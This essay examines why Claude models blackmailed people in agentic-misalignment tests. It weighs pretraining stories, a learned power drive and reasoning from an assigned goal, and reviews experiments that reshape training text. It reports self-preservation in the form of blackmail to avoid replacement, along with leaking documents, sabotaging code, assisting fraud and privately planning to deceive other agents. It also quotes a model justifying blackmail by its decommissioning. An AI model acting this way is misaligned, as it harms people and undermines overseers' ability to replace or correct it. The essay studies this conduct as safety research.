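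Accounts of Claude's blackmail vary in how much context they include. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the scenario left the model only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail. It also quoted Anthropic's finding that the model generally preferred to protect itself by ethical means. Anthropic's own safety report used the word "self-preservation", so journalists did not invent that reading.

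Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, described Anthropic's later study of many companies' models as a test of whether they would carry out malicious plans to ensure their continued existence. But in some versions of the study, the model faced no threat of replacement, only a new conflict between the company's aims and the goal in its instructions. Some models still leaked confidential documents, which a survival drive would not explain. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no instance of such behaviour in real use (quoted by Willison).

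Survival dominates these reports partly because the researchers wanted a striking example. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, whom Willison quotes, said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" in government. That is a legitimate purpose, but an example chosen for its effect on policymakers is not a representative sample of what models do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the researchers' follow-up (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. A reader who had concluded from the headlines that AI systems want to survive would not have predicted these behaviours.

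Further tests make the blackmail look less like the product of a fixed drive, but they don't show that the models were only pretending. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study of ten models in which the rate of blackmail fell from 38.73% to 1.21% when the models could take their concerns to a channel under outside control. This shows how much the blackmail depended on the lack of another way to object. It doesn't rule out a survival motive, because a model that wanted to survive might also have tried that channel first. The same paper reports that models blackmailed more often when they treated the scenario as real in their reasoning than when they treated it as a test, which counts against the idea that they were knowingly performing for an examiner.

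### Did the stories cause the behaviour?

In May 2026, Anthropic proposed that stories about AI can also influence how AI behaves. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, the company wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". On this account, Claude learned from people's stories that a threatened machine fights back, and it did the same when a test put it in that position.

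Anthropic's own publications are more cautious than this post. The public summary, *Teaching Claude why*, says only that the behaviour came mostly from the pretrained model and that post-training had failed to discourage it. The technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), says that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted the words "most likely". The Next Web (2026) treated the matter as settled and wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". It contrasted this with a model that really had goals, although a model could learn a goal from stories as easily as a phrase.

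Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible causes of Claude's behaviour in the blackmail scenario. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the wrong thing. Training on other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the scenario it was an agent with tools.

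In a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the prompt had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and that the further it gets from the Claude character, the more it relies on its general expectations of how an AI behaves. The result suggests that safety training tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude. It doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from, since a model could have learned about sabotage from thrillers that don't involve AI.

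Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In the best case, a large set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories narrated the character's thoughts as well as its actions, and the researchers say they are unsure which features of the stories mattered.

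This is good evidence that what a model reads about AI can change what it does. But a treatment can work without reversing the original cause, as when a painkiller relieves a headache that came from lack of sleep. The researchers also trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens, or pieces of text, of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests, and those examples had cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. That result doesn't show that Claude had blackmailed people because it had read too little advice.

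The evidence against the other two causes is also incomplete. When the researchers ran a small version of the post-training, misbehaviour fell slightly, and later reinforcement learning reduced it further. But these runs used training aimed at alignment and harmlessness, so they did not test whether training on coding and similar tasks had made Claude worse. Yet Anthropic had shown that a model that learns to cheat on such tasks may go on to sabotage safety research.

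Hyperstition is a word for ideas that bring about what they describe. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical forum post, gives two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have drawn on the many stories in which one person blackmails another, with itself as an employee about to lose a job. The email about the affair is also the sort of detail that a story includes only because someone will use it later. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have given Claude a weak drive for power. In either case, a large number of stories about kind AIs could have hidden the cause.

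One commenter replied that the cause and the best remedy are separate questions, and that the effect of the good stories at least shows that pretraining still influences behaviour after post-training. This is a fair defence of the weaker claim in Anthropic's summary. The claim on X is specifically about text depicting evil AI, and none of these experiments removed or added such text.

The model's words suggest another explanation. In one version of the scenario, it was instructed to serve American interests. In a typical passage of its reasoning, it called this its primary goal, noted that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", and decided on blackmail. This is almost exactly Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. The passage may not reveal what caused the behaviour, and a model trained on Omohundro's or Bostrom's writing could be repeating it. But the reason it gives for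 avoiding shutdown is the assigned goal, whereas the phrase "interested in self-preservation" implies that survival is itself the aim.

### Pretraining with and without stories about AI

An independent group, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), did vary the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including documents that mentioned characters such as HAL unfavourably, which removed about 9% of the text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

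The models then answered questions with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown, but useful for many goals. The researchers had written documents about the situations in the first set of questions but not about those in the second. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| What the model read | First set of questions | Second set |
|---|---|---|
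| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models worse. But the filter removed news, research and fiction together, so the result can't be attributed to stories in particular. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect, and only in situations they described. Choosing the misaligned option 51% of the time is also not a sign of a strong preference for it, because a model choosing at random would do so half the time.

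After post-training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still did much better than the one trained on ordinary text, at 9% against 34% when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to identify and remove in post-training. If so, a developer who removed every story like *The Terminator* from the training data might lose this benefit.

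Tice and colleagues also trained models on old novels rewritten to include a cheerful, loyal AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. These novels helped far less than the short, direct documents about high-stakes choices, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, but their models were larger and their stories explained how the character reached its decisions. Tice and colleagues' models were too small to act as agents, so the experiment measured which option a model picks, not whether it would carry out blackmail. The cost of training also kept the researchers from repeating each run to see how much the results vary by chance.

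Text about people can have similar effects. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, further trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on matched sets of documents that described the same tasks but gave AI users different motives. Users mostly wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another. The copy trained on the documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies.

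In a simulation where several agents share a limited resource, researchers placed one agent that had read about exploitative users among four ordinary ones. All 15 groups used up the resource before the year was over, and in every run that agent had privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When the agent had read about helpful users instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the year. Training on writing about misaligned AI did not reproduce the same pattern of beliefs and behaviour. A model can therefore become deceptive after reading that people are exploitative, and stories about evil machines are only one possible source of deception.

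The format of the text also matters, and training on documents about villains does not always make a model act like one. Vetter and colleagues, who had traced emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination, also trained models directly on those documents. The original human-written texts did not make the models broadly misaligned, but questions and answers that a model had written from them did, and much more so than ones written from random documents. The models had already finished pretraining, so this doesn't show that such texts are harmless during pretraining.

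### What would establish the cause

Researchers could use matched documents, as Kumar and colleagues did, to test directly whether stories about AI have a special influence on models. They could write one set of plots about an AI facing shutdown and another about an employee facing dismissal, with the same office, affair and emails. In half of each set the main character would resort to blackmail, and in the other half accept the decision. They would then train copies of one model on each of the four versions and run the blackmail scenario on each copy. If AI stories have a special influence, training on the AI blackmail stories should raise the blackmail rate more than training on the human ones.

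That would show that such stories can cause blackmail, but not that they caused Claude's. For that, researchers would have to repeat Claude's pretraining without them, keep the later training the same, and repeat the whole procedure enough times to exclude chance. They would also need to remove other kinds of text separately. The proposed causes predict different changes in the rate of blackmail:

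| Main cause | No stories about hostile AI in pretraining | No stories about human blackmail in pretraining | No reinforcement learning on coding and similar tasks | The model learns that its replacement will pursue the same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | Falls | Little change | Little change | Little change while the scene still resembles the stories |
| Stories about people | Little change | Falls | Little change | Little change while the scene still resembles the stories |
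| A drive for power from reinforcement learning | Little change | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Reasoning from the assigned goal | Little change | Little change, unless blackmail no longer occurs to the model | May fall if the model plans less well | Falls |

The last column is by far the easiest to test, because it requires only a new sentence in the emails. Testing the others requires retraining a large model, and even Tice and colleagues' small models each took about 20,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip.

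The causes could also work together. Claude must have learned what blackmail is and that it can work, almost certainly from human writing. The assigned goal could then have given it a reason to use that knowledge, and the gaps in its safety training could have left nothing to stop it. In that case, removing the stories, changing the goal or extending the safety training would each lower the rate of blackmail, and a researcher who tried only one of these could easily conclude that they had found the whole cause.
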